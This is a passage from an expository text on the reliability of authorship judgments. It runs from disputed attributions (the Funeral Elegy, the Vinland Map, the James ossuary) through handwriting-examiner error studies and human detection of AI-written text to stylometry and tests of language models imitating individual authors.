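Foster's results depended on his choice of words, texts and counting rules. He started with nine common words that Shakespeare used at a steady rate, but dropped four of them ("by", "in", "to" and "with") because he thought other writers used them at similar rates. The critic MacDonald Jackson found that the poem failed tests based on the dropped words, and suspected unconscious bias. Craig (2002), in *Common-words frequencies, Shakespeare's style, and the Elegy by W. S.*, found that "by" might be the best Shakespeare marker of them all. He also repeated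 Foster's tests on the other five words with slightly different texts and counting rules, and the poem, which had passed all five for Foster, failed on "not" and "that".

Ward Elliott and Robert Valenza, who ran a rival set of computer tests in California, had already rejected Shakespeare's authorship of the poem in a paper published in January 1997. According to their later account, *So Much Hardball, So Little of It Over the Plate* (Elliott and Valenza, 2002), Foster dismissed their figures as "worthless". They were hardly neutral about him, but their conclusion about the poem was correct.

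Foster changed his mind because the French scholar Gilles Monsarrat proposed a better candidate, the dramatist John Ford. Washington Examiner's *The Standard Reader* recounts that Monsarrat came to suspect Ford while translating the poem. He published his case in 2002, and Foster and Abrams conceded in June of that year, thirteen years after Foster's book. Foster explained in Times Higher Education that the methods he trusted most tied "W. S." more closely to Ford than to Shakespeare.

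Foster had noticed the poem's resemblance to Ford's work in 1989 but took Ford for an imitator. Ford knew the Peter family, and Foster could not believe that he would deceive them in a funeral poem. Foster therefore ruled out the most likely author because of a guess about motive. A test that measures only how closely a poem resembles Shakespeare's work can't distinguish Shakespeare from another poet who writes like him.

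The original mistake was accepting as Shakespeare's a poem that he almost certainly didn't write. The case for Ford also rests on style. Vickers, who also argued for Ford in 2002, counted several hundred close parallels between the poem and Ford's work, but Foster cautioned that there was still too little evidence to "convict" Ford.

### The Vinland Map

The Vinland Map shows part of North America and was supposedly drawn by Europeans in the fifteenth century, before Columbus sailed. A dealer offered it to the British Museum in 1957, but the museum rejected it as a forgery. Another dealer, Laurence Witten, bought it for $3,500 and offered it to Yale.

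Yale was wary of the map until Witten found that a medieval manuscript held by one of the university's librarians seemed to be in the same handwriting. The wormholes in the two also matched. The philanthropist Paul Mellon then paid nearly $300,000 for the map, intending to give it to Yale if scholars could authenticate it. He insisted on secrecy until they had published a book, so only three scholars took part and they could not consult specialists, according to Yale Daily News' *Yale releases new study proving — again — that the so-called oldest map*.

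Historians raised objections to the Vinland Map as soon as the book about it came out in 1965. The map showed Greenland as an island, which nobody in the fifteenth century is likely to have known. Some of the Latin was two centuries too late. The two halves of the sheet had supposedly separated along a fold, but no writing crossed the fold.

In 1973 a laboratory working for Yale found that the ink on the Vinland Map contained a titanium compound first sold in the 1920s. The argument continued because the parchment was medieval, as radiocarbon dating later confirmed, and the laboratory had tested only tiny spots of ink. In the 1980s a team at the University of California, Davis, measured only traces of titanium and suggested that the earlier samples were contaminated. The Davis study was the main scientific challenge to the verdict that the map was a fake, though Yale Daily News lists it among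 the studies that reached that verdict. The team's titanium measurements later turned out to be far too low.

Yale's final analysis, announced in 2021, scanned the whole map and found titanium wherever there was ink. Smithsonian Magazine's *Medieval Map of North America Identified as 20th Century Forgery* reports that the scans also revealed a note on the back that somebody had altered to make the map look authentic. The Yale curator Raymond Clemens said that the ink contained no new element and that the 1973 result had been enough. The full scan ruled out the objection that testing a different spot might have given a different result.

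Yale initially accepted the Vinland Map, a fake, as genuine. The book presenting the map came out in 1965, and the final analysis showing it was forged came 56 years later, in 2021. Most historians had concluded it was a fake long before then. Nobody yet knows who drew it.

### The James ossuary

The fourth case has no agreed answer. An ossuary, a stone box for the bones of the dead, went on display in Toronto in 2002 with an Aramaic inscription reading "James, son of Joseph, brother of Jesus". Few people doubted that the box was ancient, but Israeli prosecutors alleged that its owner, the collector Oded Golan, had added the last part of the inscription and covered it with a fake patina, the crust that forms on old stone.

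Kalman (2012) describes the evidence in *Israeli cleared of forging Jesus' brother's burial box relic*. Specialists in ancient writing testified that "brother of Jesus" was in a different hand from the rest of the inscription. The oxygen in the patina on those words had a different isotopic make-up from the oxygen in the patina on the other letters. Police had also taken tools, soil samples and half-finished objects from Golan's property.

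Equally eminent defence experts contested these findings. The defence also had a photograph that showed the box with its inscription already complete, and an FBI expert dated the photograph to the 1980s. The main prosecution witness, Yuval Goren, had testified that the patina in the word "Jesus" could not be natural. Under cross-examination he agreed that a groove in the word's last letter held genuine patina, and suggested that the forger had worked an old scratch into the new word.

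In March 2012, after a trial of almost seven years, the judge acquitted Golan of forgery and convicted him of three minor antiquities offences. He ruled that the prosecution had not proved forgery beyond reasonable doubt, a much stricter test than a historian would apply, and stressed that he was not declaring the inscription genuine. He added that the police laboratory had probably contaminated the inscription, which made further scientific tests on it impossible.

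The verdict changed few minds. Goren still thought the patina suspicious, and the Israel Antiquities Authority went on calling the objects in the case fakes. Kalman (2012), the only reporter to attend the whole trial, wrote afterwards that he still could not say whether they were genuine. More than twenty years later, nobody can show whether the first error was accepting a fake in 2002 or condemning a genuine inscription soon afterwards.

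### When experts share their mistakes

The old Rembrandt team believed that its judgments were more likely to be correct when they were unanimous. That holds when people form their opinions separately and make different mistakes. But the team's members had seen the same pictures and discussed them with each other, and they shared a fixed idea of how Rembrandt painted, so they were likely to make the same mistake when he painted differently.

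Suppose, for illustration, that each of three experts condemns 80% of pupils' paintings and 10% of genuine Rembrandts. One expert's rejection has a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of a pupil. If the three judge independently, all three will condemn about 51% of the pupils' paintings but only 0.1% of the genuine ones, so a unanimous rejection has a likelihood ratio of about 512.

Now suppose half of each expert's wrong rejections are of the same unusual Rembrandts, because all three have the same idea of his style. All three will then reject about 5% of genuine works. They still catch 51% of the pupils' paintings, so the likelihood ratio of a unanimous rejection falls to about 10, and the second and third opinions add almost nothing to the first.

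Later opinions often repeat earlier ones. Schwartz admits that he left the Buckland Abbey self-portrait out of his 1984 book on Rembrandt purely on Gerson's authority. A reader who found the picture missing from both his book and Gerson's might have counted two experts against it, when there was only one. Schwartz also looked at the 101 paintings in a 1956 Rembrandt exhibition whose variety had inspired the project. The project came to doubt 37 of them, but by his count Gerson had already dropped or questioned 26 of those, and the project removed only nine on its own authority.

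The editions that printed "A Funeral Elegy" have the same weakness as evidence. According to *Smoking Guns and Silver Bullets* (Elliott and Valenza, 2001), American authorities took the attribution seriously because Foster's figures had persuaded them. Their agreement therefore added little to his evidence.

Experts can also misjudge a work because the works they compare it with are misattributed, as happened while they accepted van Meegeren's forgeries as Vermeers. *The Man with the Golden Helmet*, in Berlin, was until quite recently one of the most admired paintings attributed to Rembrandt, but most scholars now reject the attribution.

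Similarly, if two AI detectors both rely on how predictable an essay's words are, the second result is poor confirmation of the first. Both may wrongly flag the Declaration of Independence as AI-written, for example. A different kind of evidence is better confirmation, such as the poplar panel in Warsaw, which could have weakened the stylistic case for Rembrandt but didn't.

### Verdicts that nobody can check

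A Rembrandt scholar may work for forty years without once learning whether an attribution was right, whereas a weather forecaster can check her forecast the next day. Without that feedback, the scholar can't know how often he is wrong, and experience can make him more confident without making him more accurate.

At least 429 of the paintings on Valentiner's list of Rembrandts are missing from Tümpel's. For each one, either Valentiner was wrong to accept it or Tümpel was wrong to reject it, but the totals don't show how many errors each made. Van de Wetering says that only about half of Friedländer's attributions of early Netherlandish paintings are still accepted. This figure compares Friedländer's judgments with those of later scholars, who could also be wrong, so it is not a true error rate.

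Wrong rejections are probably harder to discover than wrong acceptances, because a picture that hangs in a museum as a Rembrandt attracts sceptics. A rejected picture may go into storage, as the Buckland Abbey portrait did, and few people then have a reason to look at it again. Rejecting works can also make a critic look rigorous. For this reason, Friedländer thought habitual "No" men deserved no confidence unless they had also proved themselves by recognising genuine works.

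A disputed accusation of AI writing usually resembles the ossuary case. An accused student says she wrote the essay, but she would probably say so either way. Earlier drafts, the document's editing history or chatbot logs could settle the matter. If none survive, people can only judge the same words again, perhaps with a better detector. Even if the school drops the case, it hasn't established that she wrote the essay, and her teacher may still suspect her.

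Companies that build detectors get feedback by testing them on texts whose origin they know, but a teacher gets none. If she accuses ten students in a year, all ten deny it and none has kept drafts, she can't tell whether nine of them used AI or only five. Counting only the cases where drafts turn up wouldn't give her a reliable error rate either, because students who wrote their own essays are more likely to have drafts.

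## Tests of handwriting examiners and of human readers

A Rembrandt scholar or a teacher may never learn whether a verdict was right. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing people on items whose origin the researchers know. They have tested handwriting examiners this way since the 1990s, partly in response to legal scholars who complained that examiners had never shown they could do what they claimed. Similar tests of people reading text from modern chatbots began only a few years ago.

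### The FBI study

Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*, tested 86 working examiners in a study that the FBI Laboratory funded. In each comparison, an examiner looked at scans of a questioned sample, usually about half a page long, and up to five samples by one known writer. The examiner then chose one of five answers, ranging from "written" by the known writer to "not written". The researchers built 180 comparison sets and assigned each examiner 100 comparisons, including a few repeats, over about ten months. They didn't say how many sets came from a single writer.

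The researchers deliberately made the different-writer sets difficult. They used handwriting software and lay judges to find people who wrote alike, and examiners on the research team then removed the easy pairs. Ten sets paired the writing of twins. The test was easy in another respect, because nobody was trying to deceive the examiners. It included no signatures, and the researchers told the examiners that, as far as they knew, everyone had written naturally.

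| Examiner's answer | Same writer (2,863 answers) | Different writers (3,713 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the known writer | 54.0% | 3.1% |
| Probably written | 34.3% | 4.8% |
| No conclusion | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| Probably not written | 2.1% | 47.8% |
| Not written | 1.1% | 29.6% |

A false match is usually the more serious mistake, because it could tie an innocent person to a ransom note. Examiners declared a definite match about 17 times as often when the same person had written both samples as when different people had. They answered "probably written" about 7 times as often. At these ratios, either answer is useful evidence but far from proof.

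Examiners wrongly declared a definite match in 8.7% of comparisons between twins, compared with 2.5% of other comparisons between different writers. For one pair of twins, 13 of 48 examiners declared a definite match and another 19 thought a match probable. Some examiners saw this pair twice, which brought the number of definite false matches to 23. They rated 19 of those 23 comparisons easy or very easy and none difficult, so the ratings did not help identify the errors.

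Accuracy also varied widely between examiners. Eight people made more than half of the 114 definite false matches, and the least accurate of them wrongly declared a definite match in 24% of different-writer comparisons. Hicklin and colleagues found no sign that years of experience improved accuracy, but training was associated with higher accuracy. Examiners who had completed at least two years of supervised training before they first testified gave fewer definite answers, and 95% of their definite matches were right, compared with 90% for the others.

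### How the same answers give several error rates

Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, argued that 3.1% understates how often examiners wrongly implicate someone. That figure is 114 definite false matches divided by all 3,713 answers on different-writer sets. Kukucka, a psychologist, recalculated it in three steps:

1. He removed the 547 "no conclusion" answers, because an examiner who reaches no conclusion has made no judgment to be right or wrong about. This gives 114 out of 3,166, or 3.6%.
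2. He added the wrong "probably written" answers, which he counted as 147, on the ground that jurors give them as much weight as definite ones. This gives 8.2%.
3. He kept only the examiners who had compared every set assigned to them, since in his view the others had declined some. This gives 217 out of 2,388, or 9.1%, which is one in 11.

Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, said the second figure should be 9.3%. Their published percentages support this, because 4.8% of 3,713 answers is nearly 180, well above 147. They denied that the studies Kukucka cited show jurors treating "probable" and "definite" alike. They also pointed out that examiners could not choose which sets to skip. The researchers had ordered the sets so that even a half-finished test had a representative mix. Unless Kukucka's count for the examiners who finished is also too low, dropping out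 seems to have made little difference, since the 9.1% for those examiners is close to the 9.3% for everybody.

Each rate answers a different question:

| Rate | What it counts | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | Definite false matches, out of all different-writer comparisons | If an examiner compares an innocent person's writing, how likely is a definite match? |
| 3.6% | Definite false matches, out of comparisons where the examiner gave an opinion | If the examiner does give an opinion on that person, how likely is it to be a definite match? |
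| 9.3% (Kukucka had 8.2%) | Definite and probable false matches, out of comparisons with an opinion | How likely is that opinion to point towards the innocent person at all? |
| 9.1% | The same, for examiners who finished every set | Does the answer change if we leave out people who stopped early? |

Kukucka is right that the 3.1% figure favors examiners who avoid definite answers. Three examiners never gave one, so by that measure they made no errors. But combining definite and probable answers hides the fact that a definite match was much stronger evidence than a probable one. If jurors do treat the two alike, they give the weaker answer too much weight.

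In this study, 6.9% of definite matches were wrong. This is a different measure from the rates above, and it depends on the share of assigned sets that came from a single writer. That share was 44% here and could be quite different in real casework.

The two sides also disagreed about second opinions. When one examiner declared a definite false match, another examiner judging the same set made the same mistake 7.9% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, the figure would be nearer 3%, so examiners tend to get some of the same sets wrong. Still, a second examiner who didn't know the first one's answer would catch most false matches. Kukucka replied that laboratories rarely check every case this way.

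### Examiners against lay people

The FBI study didn't compare examiners with lay people, but the earlier *Writer identification by professional document examiners* (1997), by the engineer Moshe Kam and his colleagues, did. Kam's team gave more than 100 examiners 144 pairs of documents each and asked which pairs matched. Examiners wrongly matched 6.5% of the documents, while lay people of similar education wrongly matched 38.3%. The 6.5% isn't comparable with the FBI study's 3.1%, partly because Kam's team also counted "strong probability" as a match.

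The lay people found the true matches about as often as the professionals did, as the federal judge Martone (2002) noted in *United States v. Hidalgo*, but the professionals made fewer false matches. Robson, Searston and colleagues (2024), in *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching*, found something similar with difficult fingerprints. Experts recognized 77% of same-finger pairs and novices 70%, but experts rejected 88% of different-finger pairs and novices 48%.

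Critics suggested that Kam's examiners were careful because their profession's reputation was at stake, while the lay people had no reason to be. Kam's team then offered lay people various cash rewards and found no significant difference between the payment schemes. This doesn't rule out the critics' explanation, because a small reward is a weaker incentive than the fear of losing one's livelihood. But the gap between the two groups was wide, and according to Martone, even the worst professional in an earlier pilot study made fewer errors than the best lay person.

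### When someone imitates the writing

Tests with forged signatures come closer to the cases of Kujau and Hofmann. In *The Initial Profiling Trial*, Found and Rogers (2003) asked two university staff, who had acted as forgers in earlier studies, to copy a colleague's signature freehand. Each day for a week, each forger practised the signature 15 times and then made 12 attempts for the test. The researchers mixed these 168 forgeries with 50 genuine signatures and 42 that the real signer had altered on purpose. The signer had disguised half of the altered signatures in order to deny them later, and had tried to make the other half look like somebody else's forgeries.

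Twenty examiners from Australia and New Zealand, most of them working in twos or threes, judged all 260 signatures. They recognized the forgeries as imitations 95% of the time, but in 99.9% of cases they gave no opinion on whether the real signer had written them. This caution was reasonable, because when signers had made their own signatures look forged, examiners could usually see that something was wrong but could almost never say who had written them.

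The *Error rate statement* (2024) from ASFDE, a society of document examiners, lists this trial's overall error rate as 0.04%. The rate is low because nearly three-quarters of the opinions about authorship were inconclusive. Examiners named a writer in only two of their opinions on the forgeries, and both times they wrongly named the person whose signature had been forged.

Kam's team also tested signatures in *Signature authentication by forensic document examiners* (2001). Examiners accepted 0.49% of non-genuine signatures and rejected 7.05% of genuine ones, while lay people accepted 6.47% and rejected 26.1%. Rejecting a genuine signature corresponds to a detector flagging a human-written essay, and examiners made that mistake at about 14 times the rate at which they accepted fakes. In *Self-identification of electronically scanned signatures (ESS) and digitally constructed signatures (DCS)*,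 lay people judging real and simulated versions of their own signatures were right only 57.6% of the time.

Found and Rogers's programme at La Trobe University ran for about a decade. *Forensic Handwriting Examination and Human Factors* (2021), published by NIST, the US standards agency, gives its totals. Examiners gave no opinion on 43% of signatures, and 7.3% of the opinions they did give were wrong. For handwritten text, they gave no opinion on 25% of samples, and 3.4% of their opinions were wrong.

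However, group averages don't reliably predict how accurate any one examiner will be. NIST gives the results of seven examiners in one of the signature trials. One was right about every genuine and every disguised signature but accepted 53% of the forgeries. Another accepted no forgeries but rejected two-thirds of the genuine signatures, apparently because the examiner treated any difference as a sign of another writer. A third examiner made no mistakes and was undecided only about some of the disguised signatures.

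Results for disguised signatures were equally uneven. In the 2003 trial, examiners correctly attributed 89% of the signatures that the signer had disguised and got none wrong. In an unpublished 2001 trial that Martone cites, only 55% of the opinions examiners gave on disguised signatures were correct. Dyer, Found and Rogers (2008), in *Insight Into Forensic Document Examiner Expertise*, asked 8 examiners and 12 students to tell disguised signatures from forged ones. The examiners made 28% of all the errors, or a little over half as many per person as the students. They also took longer and weighed several features of a signature, while students tended to base their decision on a single conspicuous one.

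Routine proficiency tests seem to give examiners little practice at detecting simulated writing. NIST reports that a leading provider's tests from 2007 to 2017 included no simulated handwriting or signatures. The forgers in the research trials were amateurs with a week's practice, not fluent imitators like Kujau.

### People judging AI text

Some people are very good at recognizing AI text. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine freelancers to read non-fiction articles of about magazine length. The full test had 300 articles in five batches of 60. Half came from publications such as the New York Times, and a model wrote a counterpart to each with the same title and subtitle. The readers never saw the titles.

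Four of the nine readers didn't use chatbots for writing. They judged only the first batch, caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. Yet they rated their certainty at 4 out of 5 on average. The other five regularly used chatbots for work such as editing. On the same batch, they caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3% of the human ones.

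Frequent use alone isn't enough, though. After one reader did very well in a pilot, Russell and colleagues recruited ten more people with a similar background and kept only the four who passed two rounds of screening. The first batch was part of that screening, so its results overstate the experts' accuracy. The other four batches are a fairer test because they weren't used to select the experts.

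The five experts did best as a group. By majority vote, they misjudged one of the 300 articles, labeling an AI article as human, and only one of the software detectors in the comparison did as well. They wrongly flagged none of the 150 human articles, though that result is consistent with an underlying false positive rate of up to about 2%. Individually, the experts caught an average of 87% of AI articles and wrongly flagged 5.6% of human ones. A flag from one expert therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 15, not far from that of a handwriting examiner's definite match.

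The experts mentioned vocabulary most often, in 53% of their explanations. They looked for words that chatbots overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament". Sentence structure, such as lists of exactly three things, came up in 36%, grammar in 25%, originality in 24% and quotations in 22%. One expert noticed that everyone quoted in an AI article tended to sound alike. The inexperienced readers also looked at vocabulary, but took any fancy word as a sign of AI. They also expected AI to make more grammatical mistakes than people, when it actually makes fewer.

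For the last batch, Russell and colleagues paid each expert for a list of the clues they used, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and told OpenAI's o1-pro to write articles that would fool a reader using the guidebook. The experts' majority vote still identified all 30 of these humanized articles and mislabeled no human-written ones. The experts said the model had removed some clues but left others. For instance, it named real people instead of inventing them, but gave them titles like "Dr." more often than journalists do.

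Individual experts were less reliable than the vote on the humanized articles. One expert, who took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, caught none of them. Another caught 90% but wrongly flagged 23% of the human articles. The vote worked because the experts, unlike the Rembrandt team, relied on different clues and so made different mistakes. A teacher reading alone has no other readers to correct their mistakes.

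### Tests since 2025

The models in that test date from 2024, so the result may not hold for current ones. A small later test had a similar result. *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026) reports that one informed reader judged 120 introductions to research articles, some written by people and some by Claude, without knowing the mix. The reader got 108 right, mistaking six AI introductions for human and six human ones for AI. With only one reader, the test can't show how common this skill is.

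Most people can't identify AI-written text as well as Russell's experts. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected judgments from 1,054 people on news text from human writers and six models, and found that they couldn't reliably tell the two apart. People who reported more expertise were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.35. But participants made only about two judgments each, too few to identify any who were as good as Russell's experts.

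In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 on AI text, images and voices. Only two of the 24 results for text were clearly better than chance. This probably understates what some readers can do, because Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of readers and ignored how many texts each one judged. For example, two people who rated statements modelled on applications to a physical therapy course identified the AI-written ones with 97% and 99% accuracy, but this didn't count as clearly better than chance because there were only two readers.

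One of the two successful studies suggests that people detect AI better when they are warned about it. Participants who knew that their conversation partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who hadn't been told. The study had only 21 participants, so the size of the difference is uncertain. People in detection tests nearly always know that some items are fake, but an editor reading a trusted reporter's copy may not be looking for AI.

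### Practice and deception

The skill is real in both fields, but experience alone doesn't guarantee it. In the FBI study, handwriting examiners with decades of practice were no more accurate than newer ones, possibly because casework seldom reveals who actually wrote a document. Formal training, by contrast, uses samples of known origin. Russell's experts received no feedback during the test, but people who edit chatbot output for a living read a lot of text they know is AI-written, which may have taught them more than a short lesson would. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which training raised readers' accuracy on text from GPT-3, a 2020 model, only to about 55%.

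People who try to spot AI text also have to learn new clues as companies update their models, whereas a handwriting examiner's suspects don't all change their habits at once. One of Russell's experts had learned to watch for invented names, and 63% of the GPT-4o articles contained an Emily or a Sarah. That clue lost much of its value with o1-pro, which tended to use the names of real people. Another expert, who had never used Claude, caught 80% of its articles but wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the same batch.

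Neither the handwriting examiners nor the human readers faced much determined deception in these tests. The FBI study included none, and the signature trials used amateur forgers. Russell and colleagues went further, adjusting their humanizing prompt until its articles could fool Russell herself. But they didn't keep revising the articles until the five experts judged them human-written. A student can revise this way against a public AI detector but not easily against a teacher, so in that respect a human reader is harder to fool than software.

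## Identifying authors by style

Stylometry means identifying authors by measurable habits of style. It is the closest forensic precedent for AI-text detection because the analyst has only the words to work with. It has had one celebrated success and one disaster in court, and researchers have measured how well it works when writers try to deceive the analyst.

### The Federalist Papers

In 1787 and 1788 three men published newspaper essays under the name "Publius", urging New Yorkers to ratify the American Constitution. Historians generally agree that Alexander Hamilton wrote 51 of the 85 essays, James Madison 14 and John Jay five, and that Hamilton and Madison wrote three together. Hamilton and Madison each claimed to have written the remaining 12.

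The statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace took up the 12 disputed essays in the early 1960s. Mosteller already knew that sentence length didn't separate the two men, according to the contents list of their book on Booktopia. They then considered pairs of synonyms, such as "big" and "large", but the essays contained too few. They settled on function words, such as "by", "to" and "upon", which writers need whatever their subject. They chose 30 words from a pool that included a starting list of 70, which *From Small to Large Language Models* (2025) reprints, and checked them on other essays of known authorship before turning to the disputed ones. The check mattered because analysts still have no agreed list of function words, according to *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026), and a poor choice of words helped mislead Foster about "A Funeral Elegy".

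Hamilton used "upon" about three times per 1,000 words, 18 times as often as Madison, Time reported. In an essay of 2,000 words, Hamilton would therefore use it about six times and Madison about a third of a time. If a word turns up at random but at a steady rate, the probability of finding it exactly *k* times when the expected number is *m* is

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

| Uses of "upon" in 2,000 words | Probability if Hamilton wrote it | Probability if Madison wrote it | Likelihood ratio |
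|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 72% | 289 for Madison |
| 1 | 1.5% | 24% | 16 for Madison |
| 2 | 4.5% | 4.0% | 1.1 for Hamilton |
| 3 | 8.9% | 0.44% | 20 for Hamilton |

Each extra "upon" shifts the odds 18-fold towards Hamilton. The ratios for several words are combined by multiplying them. If the essay has no "upon" and another word favours Madison by 3 to 1, even starting odds become 867 to 1 for Madison, provided the two words vary independently. These odds are too extreme, because writers tend to use a word often in some essays and rarely in others. Mosteller and Wallace also used a formula that allows for this variation, which gives less extreme odds.

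They concluded that Madison wrote all 12 essays. Time reported that even the weakest case had odds of 80 to 1, and most historians had reached the same answer by other means. Juola (2006), in *Authorship Attribution*, calls the Federalist an almost perfect test for such methods, because both candidates left undisputed essays from the same months, on the same topic and for the same newspapers. However, *The Non-Traditional Case for the Authorship of the Twelve Disputed "Federalist" Papers* questions whether 14 essays by Madison were enough to compare with 51 by Hamilton, and quotes a remark that editors had made nearly a thousand small changes to the text. The result also depended heavily on the short list of candidates, because the calculation would have favoured one of the two men even if neither had written the essay.

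### Cusum in court

Cusum, short for "cumulative sum", is a charting method that Andrew Morton adapted in the late 1980s to find out whether more than one person had written a text. He believed that everyone uses certain kinds of words at a steady rate, in speech as well as writing. One such "habit" was the use of words with two or three letters. The analyst worked as follows:

1. Take the length of each sentence, subtract the average length, and plot the running total of the differences. Sentences of 10, 20 and 30 words average 20, so the line goes to −10, stays there and returns to 0.
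2. Plot the same kind of line for the number of habit words in each sentence.
3. Rescale the second line and lay it over the first.

If the lines separated, Morton took it as a sign that somebody else had written part of the text.

Defence lawyers used cusum from 1990 to argue that police had inserted incriminating sentences into their clients' confessions. The method seemed to work on very short texts, and Morton said that jurors could easily follow it by watching one transparent chart slide over another. Supporters such as Farringdon, in *Analysing for Authorship* (1996), presented it as objective. Canter and Chester observed in *Investigation into the claim of weighted Cusum in authorship attribution studies* that its claims were very attractive to lawyers. The Birmingham Six case had also recently shown English judges that police evidence about confessions could be false.

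Holmes and Tweedie (1995), in *Forensic Stylometry*, report that cusum evidence played a vital role in July 1991, when appeal judges in London decided that Tommy McCrossen's conviction was wrong. Lawyers used it again that November at Frank Beck's trial in Leicester, and soon afterwards in the Irish courts.

The psychologist David Canter published damaging tests in 1992. He calculated the correlation between the two lines on more than a hundred charts and counted anything below 0.9 as a sign of mixed authorship. That rule labeled texts by a single author as mixed more often (48%) than texts he had spliced together from different authors (35%).

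Morton insisted on judging charts by eye, so Canter also tried that. He gave the charts to a research assistant who was sympathetic to the method but didn't know where any of the texts came from. The assistant judged 62% to 68% of the charts in every group to be mixed, whether the texts had one author or several. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1, so the verdicts were no evidence of whether a text had more than one author. Cusum therefore couldn't settle whether McCrossen's confession was genuine.

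Sandford and Aked, in *A critical examination of assumptions underlying the cusum technique of forensic linguistics*, found why the method failed. The lines separated when the rate of the habit changed, whether or not the author changed. Holmes and Tweedie put five of Jane Austen's sentences into a passage by the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein, and the chart showed no break near the joins. The chart for a Conan Doyle story, all by one author, showed many breaks.

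Cusum had looked convincing partly because its supporters usually knew who had written the texts. Morton and a colleague had charted the end of Austen's part of *Sanditon*, which another writer finished, and found a clear break where the author changed. But when Holmes and Tweedie charted only Austen's 23 sentences, Morton's rule indicated a change of author within them too. Morton had also used a scale that made the earlier gaps look smaller. A live British television programme later challenged him to attribute texts he had never seen. According to an account quoted in Juola's survey, he couldn't tell a convicted felon's writing from the Chief Justice of England's.

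Even with better methods, analysts can be biased by knowing which answer is wanted. In *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis*, the linguist Grant recalls that London's anti-terrorism police called him in 2004 and said they would have to release a suspect in forty hours unless they could prove the suspect had written a certain document. Grant now thinks he had compromised his analysis before it began.

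### When writers disguise their style

Hamilton and Madison weren't trying to defeat a word count. A writer who was could add six uses of "upon" to a 2,000-word essay that had none, and that word alone would then favour Hamilton by more than 100,000 to 1. Other words would still point to Madison, but changing them may not take much work either. *Adversarial Stylometry* (Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt, 2012) cites a calculation in which 14 changes per 1,000 words were enough to shift the attribution of the disputed essays from Madison to Hamilton.

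Brennan and colleagues then tested whether ordinary people could do this without knowing which words mattered. They recruited 45 people online, in addition to 12 volunteers from an earlier study. Each of the 45 supplied at least 6,500 words of existing formal writing and wrote two new passages of about 500 words each. They tried to hide their style in a description of their neighbourhood, and imitated the novelist Cormac McCarthy in an account of their day after reading a 2,500-word sample of *The Road*. The task took about an hour and paid up to five dollars.

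The researchers ran three attribution methods on lists of 5 to 40 candidates. On ordinary writing, accuracy reached more than 95%, though it fell as the lists grew longer. On the disguised passages, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing (20% with five candidates and 2.5% with 40) for all but the method with the most features, 557. When McCarthy was among the candidates, the methods attributed up to 67% of the imitations to him. In the earlier study, Brennan and Greenstadt's *Practical Attacks Against Authorship Recognition Techniques*, the 12 volunteers had succeeded 68% to 91% of the time, depending on the method.

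People mostly disguised their writing by using shorter words and simpler, shorter sentences. Software at the time disguised writing less well. When the researchers machine-translated passages into German or Japanese and back, the best method for identifying authors was hardly less accurate, and the passages often lost some of their meaning.

The experiment probably overstates how well disguise works. Nobody wrote the neighbourhood description in their normal style, so some of the drop may have come from the change of task. FORRT's *Adversarial stylometry*, an entry in a database of replication studies, reports that researchers reproduced the calculations in 2026 but lists the overall outcome as mixed.

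The same team, Afroz, Brennan and Greenstadt, next asked whether a program could detect disguise even if it couldn't name the writer. In *Detecting Hoaxes, Frauds, and Deception in Writing Style Online*, they trained a classifier on ordinary, disguised and imitative passages by 68 people. It scored 96.6% overall on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, but most of the passages were ordinary, and it scored lower on disguise (89.5%) and imitation (85%).

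Those scores may partly reflect the tasks participants were given. They had to describe their day in the third person, and the most useful words for detecting imitation included "she", "he" and "herself". The classifier did much worse on winning entries from contests for imitating Hemingway and Faulkner, recognizing only 57% of them as imitations.

Afroz and colleagues also tried the detector on "A Gay Girl in Damascus", a blog supposedly by a Syrian woman named Amina but written by an American man, Thomas MacMaster. It flagged 14% of the posts, no more than its errors would explain, so his practised disguise was harder to detect than the one-hour attempts. Ordinary attribution did better, linking 54% of the posts to MacMaster once he was on the list of suspects. But it linked him to none of the messages he had written as Amina in an online discussion group.

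### Language models as imitators

People who imitate someone's writing tend to copy the features they notice. Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife, Debbie, and then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He noticed that she often used semicolons and used them too, but forensic linguists saw that hers had a different grammatical function. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) recall the case and ask whether a language model would imitate someone more successfully.

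In one study, researchers gave GPT-4o samples of a person's emails, text messages or tweets and told it to rewrite someone else's text in the style of the samples. They then ran six methods that judge whether two sets of texts have the same author. Most of the results correctly indicated that the imitations and the samples had different authors, although one method was often undecided. Elaborate instructions, in which the model planned its imitation and voted on drafts, worked no better overall than a one-sentence instruction.

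Some methods rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than they rejected texts by other people. On the emails, one method's rejection rate was 69% higher, in relative terms, for the imitations. Zeng and Nini think this is partly because people repeat their favourite words and phrases, while GPT-4o varied its vocabulary more than the people it imitated. If so, some of these methods were partly detecting that the text was AI-written.

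Models newer than GPT-4o (2024) also struggled. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, gave six models three reviews by each of 100 Amazon customers, and another three in a second round. They asked the models to write a new review in each customer's style about a different kind of product. An imitation passed if a program that measures differences in style placed it close enough to the customer's own reviews.

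| Model | Imitations that passed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% |
| GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% |

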